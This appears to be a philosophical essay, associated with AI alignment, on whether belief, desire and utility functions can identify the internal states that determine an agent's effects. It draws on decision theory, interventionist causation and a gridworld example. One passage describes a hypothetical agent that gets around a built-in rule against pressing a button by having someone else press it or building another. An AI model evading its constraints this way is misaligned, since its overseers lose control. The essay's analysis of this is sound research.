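# Whether belief, desire and utility can pick out the internal states that determine what an agent does

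## The question and the concepts it uses

People most often explain why someone did something by citing that person's beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, makes these notions exact by assigning a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. People can use either vocabulary without looking inside the agent. A further question is whether these vocabularies can also pick out the particular internal states that determine what lasting difference the agent makes to the world.

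A woman about to go for a long walk goes back for her umbrella because, she says, she thinks it will rain. Nearly everyone would accept this explanation, though it leaves out most of the reasons for her action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the same example to point out that her belief about the rain leads her to go back only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. Someone who enjoys getting soaked can share her belief about the rain and leave the umbrella behind.

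A decision theorist would list what she can do (take the umbrella or leave it), what lies outside her control (rain or no rain) and how things could turn out. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

According to the theory, an agent should choose the act for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case with a 0.6 probability of rain and two sets of utilities.

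| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, with no umbrella to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, but carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

With the first set, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 she is sure of if she takes it. With the second set she should leave it, although both sets rank the three outcomes in the same order. The sets differ in where they place being dry but encumbered, which is halfway up from the worst outcome to the best in the first set and a third of the way up in the second. Leaving the umbrella is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst, so she should take the umbrella if the middle outcome is more than four-tenths of the way up, and leave it if that outcome is lower.

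We can do this sum for the walker without assuming that she did it herself. Economists often use expected utility to predict choices without claiming that it models the mechanism that produces them, though it predicts badly in many real situations. When expected utility is used as a theory of how people ought to choose, it doesn't describe any mechanism.

### Belief, desire and their numerical versions

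Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, mental states that consist in taking a stance towards a proposition. For example, one person can believe that it will rain, another can hope that it will, and a third can dread it. What makes one such attitude a belief and another a desire?

The usual answer appeals to the state's functional role, meaning what it does together with other states. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account on which desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, and need not involve any particular feeling. On this view, Nora wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, this action-based theory is the most widely held.

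*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) takes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire as its model. Someone desires that P if she is disposed to do things that would generally make P true, provided her beliefs are correct. She believes that P if she is disposed to do things that would generally fulfil her desires, provided P is true and the rest of her beliefs are correct too. Each definition mentions the other state, so nobody can apply either one alone. For example, carrying an umbrella fits a person who expects rain and wants to stay dry, but it fits equally well a person who expects strong sun and wants shade.

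A second way to distinguish belief from desire is by direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains through truth and satisfaction. A belief should match the world, so the walker's belief that it will rain is false if the sky stays clear. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, so if she wants to stay dry and gets drenched, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Direction of fit concerns what counts as success for a state, whereas functional role concerns what the state brings about. An account of belief and desire normally needs both, and it is not obvious in advance that one state will always have both.

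Philosophers have also disagreed about whether beliefs and desires cause anything. A man who walks to the fridge might give as his reason that he is thirsty and there is a drink inside. In the first half of the twentieth century many philosophers, influenced largely by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that such a reason makes sense of the action without being its cause. The opposite view, which owes most to Donald Davidson, has been dominant since. If the older view were right, there would be little point in searching for beliefs among the causes of behaviour.

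Credence and utility are the numerical versions of belief and desire. A credence is a degree of belief, which decision theorists model as a probability, such as the walker's 0.6 credence in rain. The formulas also allow other readings of probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for instance, took the probabilities to be objective chances. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today define it in terms of preference, so that one outcome has more utility for an agent than another just when the agent prefers it. These preferences must cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, because a ranking of outcomes alone would not have determined what the walker should do.

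A utility function therefore differs from a desire with a number attached. The walker's desire to stay dry is a single attitude towards a single proposition, whereas her utility function scores every outcome, and those scores already reflect both her dislike of getting wet and her dislike of carrying things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the subject as being as much about beliefs and desires as about choice, and stresses how an agent's attitudes cohere. Coherence is a property of the whole collection of attitudes, and one can establish it without saying how many separate attitudes there are.

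### Which state is meant

To individuate a state is to give a criterion for which state is meant and when two states count as the same. For beliefs, the obvious criterion is the proposition believed. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and most people now believe it too, so in one legitimate sense they share a belief with him. They share it even though he would have expressed it in Italian and nothing in his brain need have resembled what goes on in theirs.

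The content of a belief is the proposition it represents as true. Its carrier is the physical thing that has this content, such as an arrangement of neurons, a sentence on paper, or a pattern of charge in a memory chip. Different carriers can share the same content. In ordinary talk, "her belief" can mean either what she believes or her stored record of it, but the difference matters for explaining action. On Gottlob Frege's classical view, propositions are abstract objects outside space and time. If only concrete things have effects, as is usually assumed, then a proposition cannot move anyone's arm, and any effect a belief has on action must come from its carrier.

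In some computer programs, we can identify the carrier of a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs built around a large language model (a network trained to continue text) and supplied with files of memories and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent's initial written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. The content of its desire is that there be a party, and the carrier is a line of text that a programmer could delete. That line affects behaviour only because the surrounding program feeds it to the language model, which turns it into a plan.

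No one has found such files in people, and philosophers disagree about whether it would matter if people had none. Representationalism is the view that having a belief or desire consists in having an inner representation with the right content and the right causal role. On this view, two agents who behave exactly alike could still differ in what they believe, because only one has the representation. Interpretationism, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being well explained by ascribing them. This depends on how the agent behaves or would behave, and requires no particular inner structure.

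An imaginary case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the difference between interpretationism and representationalism. Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He files returns on time and follows the scoring without trouble. An interpretationist can credit him with the belief that a field goal is worth three points from this behavior alone, whereas a representationalist needs to know something about what is inside him.

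The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a related contrast between two views of belief. He argues that representationalism requires stored contents but is largely neutral about how far they guide behaviour. Dispositionalism, his own view, equates belief with a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and reason, and he takes it to require that beliefs guide behaviour but to be neutral about whether contents are stored. Someone looking inside an agent for the state that steers it is looking for stored contents that also guide behaviour.

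### Where the question comes from

That demand is the subject of several 2023 essays by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. In April, Benson-Tilsen (2023) asked what determines a mind's effects on the world. He meant the direction of its ultimate effects, leaving aside intermediate steps that it may later undo. A complete list of neurons and inputs would in a sense answer him, but he rejects it as being at the wrong level. If someone asks why you moved your hand like that, the helpful answer is "I was trying to snap my fingers", not a list of neural firings. He was looking for what he calls a determiner, an element of the mind through which somebody could specify the mind's effects, and he allowed that some minds may contain none.

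In June, in *Telopheme, Telophore, and Telotect*, Benson-Tilsen offered an idealised agent's utility function as the plainest example of an internal state that determines what an agent does. He wrote that changing the function changes where the agent steers, as turning a rudder changes a boat's course. He also warned that talk of putting a goal into an agent assumes the agent has a slot for one.

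Benson-Tilsen made the claim about concepts in September, in *A Hermeneutic Net for Agency*. He wrote that "we don't know what sort of mental element determines the effects of a mind", at least not well enough to specify those effects, and that existing concepts are either confused or not even potentially adequate. He counts a concept as confused if it is inexplicit, lumps different things together, is used inconsistently, or contradicts itself. His leading example is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept and assist correction by its designers. He finds it easy to imagine a mind that welcomes correction because it believes itself flawed, perhaps even in its ideas about what a flaw is. But when he tries to restate this with a utility function, he captures only some of the properties he wanted. He does not derive this result or say which fault each familiar concept has.

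Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be a mistake to drop the idea of wanting. If a system chooses its actions for their consequences, something determines which consequences it aims at, and a theory that avoids the word "wanting" will have to bring the same idea back under another name. His position is easy to confuse with eliminativism, which is older and more drastic. Eliminativists hold that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs and desires, like phlogiston, do not exist.

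The question matters in practice to designers of AI systems, because they cannot run a system in every situation it will meet and adjust it until all the results are acceptable. Even a program that sorts lists has too many possible inputs for that, so its designer relies on understanding how it works. To do the same for a system that learns and plans on its own, a designer needs to know what to look for inside it, and the natural candidates are "its goals" and "its beliefs". If those terms fail to single anything out, a designer could inspect or edit something that fits the description of a goal and leave the system's eventual effects largely unchanged.

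Benson-Tilsen's complaint contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that the concepts are inconsistent because their own criteria give conflicting verdicts about the same agent at the same time. Suppose the walker sincerely says that it will not rain but takes the umbrella anyway, though she has no other use for it. A criterion based on sincere speech and a criterion based on action then disagree about what she believes, so a concept that treats each as sufficient is inconsistent. Showing this requires criteria that someone has actually stated, such as Stalnaker's. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that the label "folk psychology" sometimes stands for a theory and that, on some readings, folk psychology makes no claims. On those readings, it contains nothing that could be false or contradictory.

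The other claim is that the concepts are not specific enough. A consistent concept can still fail to settle which internal state it refers to, because several states fit it equally well or because it only describes the agent as a whole. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of addition in a computer. Few concepts are more coherent than addition, yet it is hard to say where in the computer it happens. The arithmetic unit is part of the answer, but very large numbers spill into main memory, the program code plays a part, and long arrays may go to the graphics processor. It would be true but unhelpful to say that addition happens in the whole computer.

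## What a state must do to determine an agent's effects

Nobody can use the answer "it happens in the whole computer." In his April 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen likewise expects answers about minds to be usable. He restates the question of what determines a mind's effects more than twenty times. Many of the restatements rule out an answer that is true but that a designer couldn't use, and by the end he has a list of requirements for whatever determines those effects.

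Benson-Tilsen defines a mind's effects as the lasting difference between the world with that mind in it and the world as it would have been without it. A builder's effects therefore include the house but not the scaffolding. A reader of the essay was suspicious of the idea of final effects, since everything may dissolve into disorder in the very long run, and suggested asking about the approximate direction of the effects instead. Benson-Tilsen agreed that "reversible" needs more explanation, but he considered the ordinary idea behind it sound until someone showed otherwise.

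He also has to say which things the question covers, because a bomb has enormous effects for its size, and nobody needs a theory of goals to explain them. He settles on things that have large effects in the same way that humanity has reshaped the Earth. This criterion doesn't specify how humanity did so. That it involved searching through plans, for example, would be a further claim, which might be false.

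### Two true answers that don't help

One answer is the complete list of a mind's parts and surroundings, which Benson-Tilsen grants is a sufficient cause of its effects. Reducing the list to the smallest sufficient set may not shorten it, because in a mind, as in most objects, nearly everything influences nearly everything else. Even a shorter list would be little use to a designer if it were just a tangle of neurons, because she still wouldn't know how they work with the rest of the mind or what would happen if she altered them.

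The other answer is that a mind's effects determine its effects. This is a tautology, but it would be enough for a designer who could keep running the mind and adjusting it until she liked all its effects. She can't do that even with a list-sorting program, and a lasting effect she doesn't want will already have happened by the time she sees it.

Both answers leave out the person who has to use them. Benson-Tilsen therefore splits the question in two, asking what within a mind can specify its effects and how someone outside the mind can use that element to specify them. He thinks the answer depends less on who is asking than one would expect, because almost any designer would need much the same understanding of the mind, whatever effects she wanted. He isn't certain, since one designer might alter the training data while another adds new machinery, and the two might need to know quite different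 things.

### The further demands

A determiner has to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were different. A thermostat's dial does this, since the room would end up warmer if the dial were set to 21 degrees instead of 18. Benson-Tilsen asks what would change if a mind let its designer veto its actions, or if it tried to manufacture a strawberry. A designer has to reason about alternatives like these before any of them exists.

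But nearly every part of a mind passes this test, since changing almost anything changes the effects a little. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks for an element that determines the effects comprehensively. Such an element screens off the remaining detail, meaning that once the element is given, the rest makes no further difference to the outcome. For example, a student set on becoming a surgeon will resit a chemistry exam if she fails it, and find a job if her funding runs out. These setbacks change how she becomes a surgeon, but if she is determined enough, they don't change whether she becomes one. An element like her determination would also use the rest of the mind to serve its ends, and Benson-Tilsen expects it to prevail over anything in the mind that pushed towards contrary effects.

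The whole mind is also comprehensive in this sense, but pointing to it doesn't help. So a determiner must be small compared with what it determines, or "wieldy", as he prefers to call it.

Benson-Tilsen wants an element expressed in terms of what the designer cares about, even if she must learn new ideas to understand it. Being small isn't enough. Suppose engineers found 400 weights, out of the billions of numbers that training adjusts in a large neural network, that together fixed everything the network would ever bring about. If the engineers wanted people to remain free to run their own lives, they still wouldn't know what to set the 400 numbers to. Benson-Tilsen thinks weights, neurons, transistors and probability distributions probably can't be determiners, because people don't care about them for their own sake.

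Someone studying the agent must also be able to know that the element determines what the agent does. An agent's memory could contain one decisive but unmarked line among a million. It could also contain a file labelled "goals" that the rest of the program never reads.

Finally, the determiner has to keep working as the agent grows. If a designer governed every detail of a mind for as long as it ran, nothing inside the mind would have to determine its effects, but the mind would be nearly useless, because people want a mind to find things out and make plans that they could not have supplied themselves. Benson-Tilsen calls it a shell game to say that the manufacturer specifies the effects of a mind that works largely on its own, since this doesn't explain how the mind's discoveries come to serve the effects the manufacturer intended. He doubts that rules about particular actions can keep determining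 a mind's effects as it grows. Suppose an agent has a built-in rule against pressing a certain button, but the rest of its planning favours what the button does. As it becomes more capable, it may get somebody else to press the button or build another one, so that the rule remains but no longer affects the result.

### Making the demands exact

Benson-Tilsen objects that causal explanations are at the wrong level. This is a good objection to explanations that list neurons, but causal explanations need not take that form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories based on the commonsense idea that causes are things one can use to change their effects. For example, if smoking causes cancer, getting people to stop smoking is a way to reduce cancer. On this idea, a large part of a system can be a cause just as well as a small one.

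James Woodward developed the account of causation known as interventionism. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) starts from roughly this definition: X causes Y, in given background circumstances, if and only if there are two values of X such that an intervention changing X from one to the other would also change the value of Y. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it affects Y only through X. John Locke observed that pounding an almond changes its colour. Pounding also changes the almond's taste and texture, so if a bird then refuses the almond, we can't conclude that the colour put it off.

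Under this definition, a single neuron is a cause of an agent's effects if changing it would alter them at all. For that reason, Woodward treats the definition as a minimum and adds several ways in which one true causal claim can be more informative than another.

Stability is the extent to which a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. A glass dropped on a stone floor breaks in almost any circumstances. A sneeze can make a passer-by miss a train and lose her job, but only if many other conditions are met. In discussing growth, Benson-Tilsen in effect asks for stability under an unusually severe change of background conditions, because those conditions include the rest of the agent, which the agent is rebuilding.

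Proportionality concerns whether the description of the cause fits the effect, leaving out nothing that matters. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet made the difference in the sense that the pigeon would have ignored a blue target, but someone who knew only this wouldn't know that the pigeon also pecks at crimson. Saying that it pecked because the target was red tells them which targets it pecks at. Similarly, a description of the exact voltages in a computer's memory can correctly explain what a program did without revealing that different voltages storing the same instruction would have had the same result.

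Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objected that an earlier statement of proportionality allowed bad descriptions. The counterexample is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the values correspond perfectly to pecking and not pecking, yet the variable omits every other colour. Woodward accepts the counterexample and now judges a causal claim by how fully it captures the conditions under which the effect varies.

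Franklin-Hall also argues more broadly that interventionism does too little to restrict which variables people may use, and that it therefore either fails to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. "The pigeon was in a pecking-producing state" would be vacuous in this way. So would the claim that an agent's effects depend on whichever of its states produces them, which restates the tautological answer.

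Woodward replies in part that an explanation must show what the effect depends on, not just be derivable in principle from some deeper theory. Richard Feynman, for example, said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons that underlies it. The physicists John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for working out what superconductivity depends on. Woodward's reply is a fair answer to someone who offers a complete list of neurons. It is less effective against the vacuous variable, where Benson-Tilsen's requirement that a designer can know and use the determiner helps more. The designer has to be able to find the state and change it before she has seen the effects, which she can't do if she can identify it only as "whatever produces the effects".

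Woodward calls screening off "conditional irrelevance". The pressure of a gas depends on what its molecules are doing, but given the temperature, volume and amount of gas, it makes practically no difference which molecule is where. According to *Autonomy generalised*, a paper that builds on Woodward's account, this independence can be partial, with some low-level details still mattering when others don't. We should expect at most partial independence for an agent. The student's determination may make her exam results irrelevant to whether she becomes a surgeon, but it won't make a fatal accident irrelevant.

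Specificity, in the sense that matters most here, is fine-grained control. A radio's tuning dial and power switch both affect what the listener hears, but the dial selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off. In the ideal case, each setting of the cause produces a different state of the effect, and every state of the effect has a setting that produces it. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses this notion to examine how biologists distinguish instructive causes from permissive ones. When the presence of a particular protein can set off the formation of an entire body part, biologists say that the protein merely permits the process and does not instruct it. An agent's off switch is likewise a stable and very small cause of its effects. A designer will want one, but she cannot use it to choose what the agent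 does while it is running.

A determiner that meets these standards can consist of several states. In a shower with separate hot and cold taps, neither tap alone fixes the temperature, but together they control it well. Woodward's notions don't cover everything Benson-Tilsen had in mind. One of Benson-Tilsen's counterfactuals is what would happen if a mind converged on whatever a certain decision procedure would do, and it isn't obvious which variable someone would have to change to make that happen.

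### A planner and a table of responses

Two agents live on a five-by-five grid. At each step, an agent can move one square east, west, north or south, or stay where it is. Wherever they start, both agents go east until they reach the last column, then north to the northeast corner, where they stay.

The first agent is a planner. It stores a map of the grid and, separately, a goal entry that names one square. At each step it works out a shortest route to that square, taking the east–west moves first. The second agent has a table instead of a map and a goal entry. Each row gives the move to make at one square. Twenty rows contain "east", four contain "north", and the row for the northeast corner contains "stay".

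Suppose an engineer changes the planner's goal entry to the southwest corner. The planner's next move changes in all 25 squares, and it reaches the southwest corner from every one. If she changes one row of the second agent's table, that agent's next move changes only in the corresponding square. Suppose she replaces "east" with "west" in the row for the central square. An agent that starts there steps west, finds "east" in the row for its new square, steps back, and repeats these two moves forever. It gets stuck in the same loop if it starts in either of the two squares west of the centre. From the other 22 squares, it still reaches the northeast corner.

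Some rows of the table matter more than that one. If she writes "stay" in the row for the square just below the northeast corner, the agent stops one square short on every journey that starts in the lower four rows of the grid, which is 20 journeys out of 25. But changing a single row can't make the agent stop in the southwest corner if it starts from any other square. To bring it there from everywhere, she needs to change at least nine rows, because getting there from the northeast corner takes four moves west, four moves south and an instruction to stop. With only nine changes, the agent often detours to the northeast corner before going back around the edge. To make it move as the redirected planner does, she has to rewrite the entire table.

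| | Planner's goal entry | One row of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Possible settings | 25 squares | 5 moves |
| Squares where the next move changes, in the edits to the goal entry and the central row | 25 | 1 |
| Edits needed to send the agent to the southwest from everywhere | 1 | at least 9, or 25 for the planner's routes |

The goal entry is highly specific, since each of its 25 settings gives a different final square and every square can be reached. It is also more stable than a row of the table. If somebody blocks the square just east of the centre and updates the planner's map, the planner goes round the obstacle and reaches the same final square, whereas the second agent, starting from the centre, pushes against the obstacle indefinitely. The goal entry also screens off the details of how it is stored. The engineer could move it to a different memory address or change its format without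 affecting where the planner ends up, provided the planning code could still read it.

In the original grid, the two unedited agents behaved identically in every square, so nobody could have learned which one had a compact determiner by watching them there. The difference between them also grows with the size of the grid. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the table needs a million rows, while the planner still has one goal entry.

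A small change to the planner shows why Benson-Tilsen insists on lasting effects. Suppose its goal entry names a charging station instead of a square, and its map places the station in the northeast corner. The engineer can now send the planner to the southwest from every square by changing the station's location on the map, without changing the goal. On that trip, the map entry has as much control as the goal entry did before. But if the planner can learn, it will correct its map and go elsewhere when it arrives and finds no charger. In a short test, the map entry could easily be mistaken for the state that determines the agent's effects.

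The planner meets the demands because a programmer built it to. She put the goal in one place, gave it a readable form and knew which code used it. The planner shows that the demands are consistent, at least in a toy world where the agent never revises its goal or the concepts it uses to express that goal. But it is no evidence that agents produced by evolution or training are built the same way.

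### Whether any compact determiner exists

The 2026 post *We are confused about agency* argues that its title, a common saying among researchers on the foundations of AI alignment, is probably wrong. Its author compares agency with biological life. Living things share some principles, such as natural selection, and the laws of thermodynamics limit all of them, but they survive through a great variety of mechanisms. The author thinks agency is similarly intricate and many-sided, and that existing fields such as decision theory and learning theory probably already supply most of the concepts needed to describe it.

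When pressed in the comments on what determines a mind's effects, the author doubted that the question has a clean answer in general. The same question arises about the course of an embryo's development or of an ecosystem. An embryo's genes, the chemistry of its cells and the conditions around it all contribute to its development, and a biologist who understands them well still won't find one small part that specifies the whole animal. The author also quoted Benson-Tilsen's own essay, which had conceded three years earlier, "It may be that there is no answer."

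Benson-Tilsen replied beneath the post that he doesn't know how generally the question has an answer, but that embryos and ecosystems are poor comparisons because they aren't enough like agents. He thinks an embryo carries out a collection of narrow adaptations, is fairly easy to disrupt, and won't correct its course afterward, and that this is even more true of an ecosystem. A mind, in his view, can aim itself, at least to a large degree.

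Embryos are less fragile than he says. In the 1890s the biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo after its first division, and each cell grew into a complete, smaller larva. His argument would have a gap even if embryos were that fragile. Something about a self-correcting system must fix the course it returns to, but that something need not be small. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the lowest point when someone pushes it aside, and the shape of the bowl fixes that point. A thermostat also brings a room back to one temperature, but it has a dial that sets the temperature. Self-correction is therefore good evidence that an agent's effects have a stable cause, but weak evidence that a designer could find that cause in one place and adjust it.

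The comparison with embryos doesn't rule out compact determiners, since people have built machines that have them, including the planner. It is unclear which other agents resemble the planner, and Benson-Tilsen's essay allows for many arrangements besides a component containing a utility function. A mind's effects might depend on a virtue it holds to, on tendencies that reinforce themselves, on its parts deliberating somewhat like a parliament, or on a centre of control that keeps handing over to a successor. Some of these would be much harder to use than a goal entry. A designer who knew that a parliament determined an agent's conduct would still have to find out how its members voted and whether the membership was going to change. Benson-Tilsen still thinks that ordinary talk of values and intentions, and the study of decision theory, reflect an intuition that compact determiners are possible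 or even natural.

*We are confused about agency* and one of its commenters disagree less about decision theory than the rest of their exchange suggests. *We are confused about agency* says that maximising expected utility works quite well as an account of ideal agents, but that a comparably clean theory of agents with limited time and memory is unlikely. The commenter objected that a proper theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are lifted. The reply was that this would constrain such a theory if there were one, but doesn't show that one exists. Neither side disputes that an ideal agent has a utility function, so the utility function is the obvious first candidate to test against these demands.

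## Utility: what an agent's preferences fix and leave open

Decision theorists credit an ideal agent with a utility function because of representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility. The proof constructs a utility function and, in most versions, a set of credences from the preferences alone. What this reveals about the agent depends on how many other utility functions and credences would match the same preferences.

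### What the theorems assume and deliver

Frank Ramsey produced the earliest of these results in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He begins with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. Ramsey infers that she thinks heads and tails equally likely. If she is also indifferent between that gamble and a sure cup of cocoa, cocoa lies halfway between coffee and tea on her utility scale. More gambles of this kind divide the scale more finely.

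Once the outcomes have numbers, we can work out her credences from her preferences about gambles on other propositions. Suppose the walker with the umbrella is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 4 and a gamble that gives her an outcome worth 10 if the sky stays clear and one worth 0 if it rains. Her credence in a clear sky is then 0.4.

This method can measure an agent's credences if she already has them and they already combine with her utilities as Ramsey supposes. A mercury thermometer similarly relies on mercury expanding with heat, and doesn't prove that it does. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* attributes some of the later misunderstanding of Ramsey to decision theorists who didn't separate measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about them.

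In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a theory of utility that doesn't use credences. The agent ranks lotteries whose probabilities are given, and her ranking has to satisfy four axioms. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z (transitivity). If she ranks Y between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y (continuity). And if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion (independence).

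Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences, without assuming any known probabilities. The agent ranks acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states of the world. When she compares two acts, she must disregard states in which they have the same consequence. She must also rank consequences in the same order whatever the state. Savage's proof requires infinitely many states, though later authors have proved similar results for finitely many. It also requires her to rank some very odd acts, such as one that leaves her dry in a downpour without an umbrella.

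Richard Jeffrey removed the oddity by letting the agent rank propositions, such as "it rains and I have my umbrella". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics for this version in the 1960s. The agent's preferences fix less in this version than in the others.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Credences | Utilities |
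|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Outcomes and gambles on propositions | Unique | Unique apart from zero and unit |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with stated probabilities | None | Unique apart from zero and unit |
| Savage | Acts | Unique, if utilities don't vary with the state | Unique apart from zero and unit, on the same condition |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions | Often many | Often many, each tied to its own credences |

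The freedom to choose a zero and a unit is harmless, because it is the same freedom that lets people report one temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The condition in Savage's row and the word "many" in the last row are more serious problems.

### The same preferences from different credences and utilities

Suppose the walker thinks rain and a clear sky are equally likely. She assigns a utility of 8 to staying dry with nothing to carry, 4 to staying dry with an umbrella, and 2 to getting wet. The table compares this description of her with a rival one.

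| | Rain | Clear sky | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credences in the original** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| **Credences in the rival** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave it | 1.25 | 20 | 5 |

The rival comes from multiplying every utility in the rain by 0.625, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, and every utility under a clear sky by 2.5, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.2. Credence times utility is then the same as before in each state, so every act keeps its expected utility, including acts that aren't in the table, and she would make the same choices. In the original she thinks rain and a clear sky are equally likely. In the rival she is fairly sure that it will rain, but she cares much less about what happens to her if it does.

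To exclude the rival, we have to require that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The rival breaks this requirement because it gives carrying an umbrella while dry a utility of 2.5 in the rain and 10 in the sun. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a philosophical paper on which of these descriptions really differ, shows how to build a rival from almost any probabilities, provided they don't give zero to a state that the agent considers possible. Savage's axioms can't exclude the rival, because they are conditions on preferences and both descriptions fit the same preferences.

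The requirement is also false of some people. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation she needs. Suppose $100 would be worth four times as much to him if she lived as if she died. He would then bet exactly like someone who is 80% confident that she will live and values money equally either way. Savage's method would assign him a credence of 0.8 that she will live, although he believes her chances are even.

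In Jeffrey and Bolker's version, credence and utility can change together in a different way while the preference ranking stays the same. If a proposition A has probability 0.5 and value 1, and not-A has probability 0.5 and value −1, then the value of "either A or not-A" is the probability-weighted average of the two values, which is 0. If A instead has probability 0.75 and value 2/3, and not-A has probability 0.25 and value −2, the average is still 0, and A still ranks above "either A or not-A" and not-A below it.

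That much would be easy to arrange with only three things to rank. But the same change preserves the ranking of every proposition, however finely we divide A and not-A, if we apply these rules throughout:

new P(X) = P(X) × (1 + V(X)/2)

new V(X) = V(X) ÷ (1 + V(X)/2)

The second rule never reverses an ordering as long as every value is above −2. A proposition with a value below −2 would get a negative probability, which is impossible. We can therefore exclude rivals of this kind by assuming that the agent's values have no upper or lower limit, because any such change would then give some proposition a negative probability. We can also add a fact about her beliefs, such as that she considers A no more likely than not-A. This excludes a probability of 0.75 for A, but it isn't a fact about her preferences between propositions.

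### Which rivals are real

Some rival descriptions differ only in notation. Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility also fits descriptions in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. For example, we can multiply each of the walker's credences by 9 and add 1, so that her 0.5 in rain becomes 5.5. We then adjust the formula to match by subtracting the utility once for each state. Leaving the umbrella now scores (5.5 × 2 − 2) + (5.5 × 8 − 8) = 45 and taking it scores 36. Both scores are nine times the old ones, so the ranking is the same.

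Zynda suggested that a realist about degrees of belief could count as real only what all such descriptions share. That seems to leave only the order in which the agent ranks propositions by likelihood. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects this with a comparison to length. On an ordinary scale, we add the lengths of two rods to get their length when laid end to end. If we instead wrote each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, we would multiply the two numbers to get the combined value. Nobody would conclude from this difference that length is merely an ordering.

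By the paper's test, two pairs of credences and utilities really differ if no translation, with one rule for credences and another for utilities, preserves which preferences go with which pair. Zynda's example has such a translation, so it isn't a real difference. The umbrella rival is a real difference, because a translation would have to turn 0.5 into both 0.8 and 0.2. The Jeffrey–Bolker pair is too, because 0.5 would have to become both 0.75 and 0.25.

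Attitudes to risk produce another real difference. Suppose the walker has a 0.6 credence in rain, while a second woman has a 0.7 credence but weighs a 0.7 chance as if it were 0.6 and a 0.3 chance as if it were 0.4. In a world with just two states, they choose alike. With enough states, their choices differ unless the second woman's credences also fail to add up as probabilities should. One could rule out the second woman by assuming that people weigh chances at face value, but that is an assumption about how the agent's mind works.

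### From "as if" to an internal state

Someone might try to use these theorems to find an internal state that determines what an agent does. They might argue that the agent's preferences obey the axioms and so match the expected utilities for some credences and some utility function, which means she has those credences and that utility function. They might then conclude that something inside her encodes the utility function, and that a designer who changed that encoding would change what she does.

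The planner and the agent with a table of responses are a problem for this argument. If preferences are dispositions to choose on their original grid, any utility function that fits one agent also fits the other, yet only the planner has a goal entry. No refinement of the theorems will distinguish the two agents, because their preferences are the same.

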